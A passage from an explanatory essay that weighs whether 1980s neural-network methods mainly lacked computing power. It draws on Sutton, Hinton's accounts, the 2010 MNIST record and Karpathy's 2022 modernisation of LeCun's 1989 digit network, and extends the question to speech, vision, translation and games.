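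The 2010 record only partly fits Sutton's account. A plain network matched designs with far more built-in structure, but the deformation program contains human knowledge, even though it affects the network only through the training images. The team also soon went back to convolution, which reached the same accuracy with about an eighteenth of the arithmetic. Sutton allows for this, saying that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but nothing else from the older approaches.

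Sutton's claim also differs from the compute-bottleneck thesis, with which it is often confused. The thesis holds that the old methods were sound and only the machines were too slow, whereas Sutton holds that many of the old methods were wrong because they could not have made good use of faster machines. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Statistical models, which needed much more computation, beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In his view, the knowledge-based programs would have lost even with faster computers. Mitchell gives a similar summary of the field's history in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, saying that people spent fifty years trying to write intelligent programs by hand, then found that training them was easier and worked better.

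Even if the thesis is right about backpropagation, it may not hold for 1980s AI in general. Much of that work used hand-written rules, and a record set by a neural network is no evidence about whether those programs mainly lacked computing power.

### Hinton's list

Hinton has a longer list of what went wrong. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give his summary as four points:

- The labelled data sets were thousands of times too small.
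- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers set the starting weights in a stupid way.
- They used the wrong type of nonlinearity, meaning the curve that each unit applies to its sum.

Hinton gives an earlier version in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course. He says the computers were thousands of times too slow and the data sets hundreds of times too small. He also says the deep networks were too small, and that their starting weights were typically so small that the error signals died out. He doesn't mention the curve.

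Hinton's figure for the shortfall in computing grew from thousands in one version to millions in the other, so both are rough estimates. A slightly better estimate is possible for digit recognition. Training the 2010 network in five days took a machine 36,000 times as fast as the 1989 workstation, which lies between Hinton's two figures.

Hinton's emphasis has also changed. In the undated abstract of a talk at Microsoft, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blames scarce labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights, and proposes unsupervised pre-training as the solution to both. The abstract doesn't mention slow computers. But in his Turing Award lecture, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, he lists pre-training, dropout and the new units as "a few technical advances". He says the main reason for the success of backpropagation was plenty of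 labelled data and convenient computing power, and he thinks the increase in computing power was the deciding factor. He gives much of the credit to people who built large data sets, such as Fei-Fei Li, and people who made computers faster, such as David Patterson.

Hinton and Schmidhuber agree more about computing power than their dispute over credit suggests. However, Hinton considers data important alongside computing power and thinks the technical advances mattered somewhat.

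The 2010 result bears on the four points to different degrees:

| Hinton's point | What the 2010 networks did | What follows for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| Too little labelled data | They used the 60,000 labels of 1994 and about 138 million deformed copies. | Computer-made variants could replace most of the missing images. |
| Slow computers | The largest network took 114.5 hours on a graphics card. | The last step, from 0.70% to 0.35%, depended on speed. |
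| Bad starting weights | The range suited layers of about 1,000 units. | The networks avoided the problem, so they don't show how much it mattered. |
| Wrong nonlinearity | They used tanh, an S-shaped curve. | An S-shaped curve was good enough. |

In 1989 Le Cun and colleagues had 7,291 handwritten digits for training. MNIST has only about eight times as many, far below the factor of thousands that Hinton lists for the data shortage. With the deformed copies included, the factor is about 19,000. Labels were therefore less of a bottleneck than images, at least for a task in which a program can change an image without changing its correct label.

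Bad starting weights are partly a problem of computing, because good ones can make training faster. Chintala (2014) retrained AlexNet with starting weights chosen by a method from LeCun's 1998 paper, which was already 14 years old when AlexNet won its competition. The network reached the same error in 50 epochs instead of 90, saving almost half the computing. But the wrong weights may make training hopeless in a deep network with logistic units, where the error signal can shrink by a factor of thousands on its way back to the early layers.

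Hinton's list also leaves out that researchers gave up on backpropagation. By his own account, he, Rumelhart and Williams came up with it in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it until 1985. Hinton told Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning* that he then withdrew as an author of the books that made the method famous, because he had decided Boltzmann machines were the future. By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had moved to support vector machines, which were easier to use and had a better theory.

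In his lecture on backpropagation, Hinton describes a 1995 bet between two researchers. Larry Jackel of Bell Laboratories bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big backpropagation networks work well on large data sets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton says both were wrong because the obstacle was practical: computers and data sets were too small. But if experts expected the method to disappear, few would have devoted months of machine time to it, and that must explain some of the delay.

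### Modern methods on a 1989 network

The 2010 team ran an old algorithm on new hardware. In 2022 Karpathy did roughly the reverse. He rebuilt a digit-recognition network that LeCun's group had published in 1989, kept it about the same size, and asked how much later research could have improved it.

The network was convolutional, had 9,760 weights, and read postcode digits of 16 by 16 pixels. Training it for 23 passes through 7,291 digits took three days on a Sun workstation. The group reported an error of 5.0% on 2,007 test digits.

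Karpathy believed that the original images no longer existed, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and drew the same numbers of training and test digits from them. He also had to guess some details, such as the pattern of connections between two of the layers. His version trained in 90 seconds on a laptop, some 3,000 times as fast, and had an error of 4.09%. He then made a series of changes and kept each one:

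| Change | Passes | Test error | Training computation compared with 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 4.09% | 1 |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared error | 23 | 4.38% | about 1 |
| AdamW, a newer method of descent | 23 | 3.59% | about 1 |
| Random shifts of up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% | 2.6 times |
| Dropout, and units that output zero for negative sums | 80 | 1.59% | 3.5 times |

The figures in the last column count only passes. Karpathy puts the total training time at almost four times the original, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 machine.

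The number of misread digits fell by about 60%, from about 80 to 32. Because the test set is so small, only the random shifts had an effect clearly larger than chance. They removed nearly 30 errors, a change of more than two and a half standard errors, while no other step reached one and a half. Karpathy also checked the test error after every change, which makes the final error count a little too low.

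After the switch to cross-entropy, the network got every training digit right but still misread more than 4% of the new ones. It had learned all it could from 7,291 images, which is why adding shifted copies helped so much. The same effect appeared in the plain networks of 2003 and 2010. Shifting an image by a pixel is a simple idea, but in 1989 it would have lengthened training from three days to a week.

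Karpathy briefly mentions that he trained the original version for more passes, without any of the changes, and it did not get much better. This is the most telling result for the compute-bottleneck thesis because it comes close to testing an unchanged 1980s method with more computing. But he kept the network small, and more computing might have helped a larger one more.

He also tried more data. With 50,000 training digits and 100 passes, the otherwise unchanged network had an error of 2.74%. Together with all the modern methods, the larger set gave 1.25%. Karpathy points out that this would not have made the finished network any slower. It would have made training much slower, though. A hundred passes through 50,000 digits is 5 million images, compared with about 168,000 in the original run:

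$$3\ \text{days} \times \frac{5{,}000{,}000}{168{,}000} \approx 89\ \text{days}$$

So even the gain from extra data would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation, plus the work of collecting and labelling the digits. The modern methods did better in under two weeks with the original 7,291 digits.

The two experiments suggest that knowledge can reduce errors with little extra computation when a method is new, but that later improvements depend on much more computation. Karpathy cut the error by a factor of 2.6 with about four times the computation. Going from 0.70% to 0.35% with plain networks took roughly 100 to 500 times the computation. The comparison is loose, because errors get harder to remove as they become rarer and the two networks are of different kinds.

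But Karpathy writes that if he had been working in 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. After these changes he had run out of easy improvements, and a tiny transformer did worse than the old convolutional design. Many later inventions, such as skip connections, matter mostly for much larger networks.

A faster chip would not always have helped, either. When he ran the original training on an A100, a graphics card for data centres, it was slower than on his laptop, probably because the network was too small and online training gave the card only one image at a time. Using such hardware well requires changing the training method too.

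### From digits to speech, language and planning

MNIST is unusually favourable to the claim that 1980s algorithms mainly lacked computing power. Each image contains one centred digit, there are only ten possible answers, and nearly all the labels are right. Most importantly, a short program can turn 60,000 examples into millions. Where no such program exists, training with more computing power soon uses up the available examples.

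The closest parallel is in speech recognition. In 2009 two of Hinton's students used graphics cards to train deep networks, with many layers of 2,000 units, to recognise fragments of speech sounds by choosing among 183 labels for each short stretch of sound. The networks did slightly better than methods that had taken 30 years to develop, and by 2012 a system developed from this work was running on Android phones. But the students pre-trained their networks without labels, so they weren't using a 1980s method unchanged. The network was also only one part of a speech recogniser, and in Hinton's account neural networks took over the other parts gradually.

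Recognizing photographs required more real images and more structure in the network, as well as computing power. Hinton says ImageNet was the first database of real images big enough to show what neural networks could do. Standard vision systems had stalled at an error rate of about 25%, while AlexNet, which used convolutional layers, had an error rate of 16%. Plain networks still perform much worse on ImageNet.

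Data and computing power both grew so much over the history of computer vision that their effects are hard to separate. Karpathy estimated in 2022 that large vision networks did about ten million times as many multiply-add steps per image as the 1989 network, and that the largest data sets had roughly 100,000 times as many images.

Language is a harder case for the thesis, although the basic idea is old. In 1986 Hinton trained a small network on facts from family trees, each made up of a person, a relationship and a second person. By learning to predict the last item from the first two, it also learned a list of numbers to represent each person. As Hinton recalls in *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Bengio later applied the same technique to words in real English text. Labels are no problem here, because any text contains the next word to be predicted.

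But the step from there to machine translation took new designs as well as faster machines. In 2014 groups at Google and in Montréal used one recurrent network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and another to turn the list into a sentence in the other language. Hinton says that this "sort of worked". The results got much better when the second network could also use the original words while producing the translation. This technique is called attention, and transformers build on it. Backpropagation still trains all of these systems. If "1980s algorithms" means the rule for adjusting the weights, translation supports the claim that they mainly lacked computing power about as well as digit recognition does. If it means the whole design of the network, the digit record is weak evidence, because reading a single digit doesn't require a network to relate words that are far apart.

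The best evidence on planning comes from board games, where the answer also depends on the method. Chess programs beat the world champion in 1997 through massive search on special hardware, which fits the thesis quite well. Go took another 20 years. Search was again essential, but Sutton also stresses that the programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. Self-play uses computing power to create new training examples, as deforming the images does for digits. It works because the rules of the game determine who has won. A planner that has to act in the world has no such rules to practise with, so somebody must build a good simulator or collect the experience. The digit record offers no evidence either way about that part of the problem.
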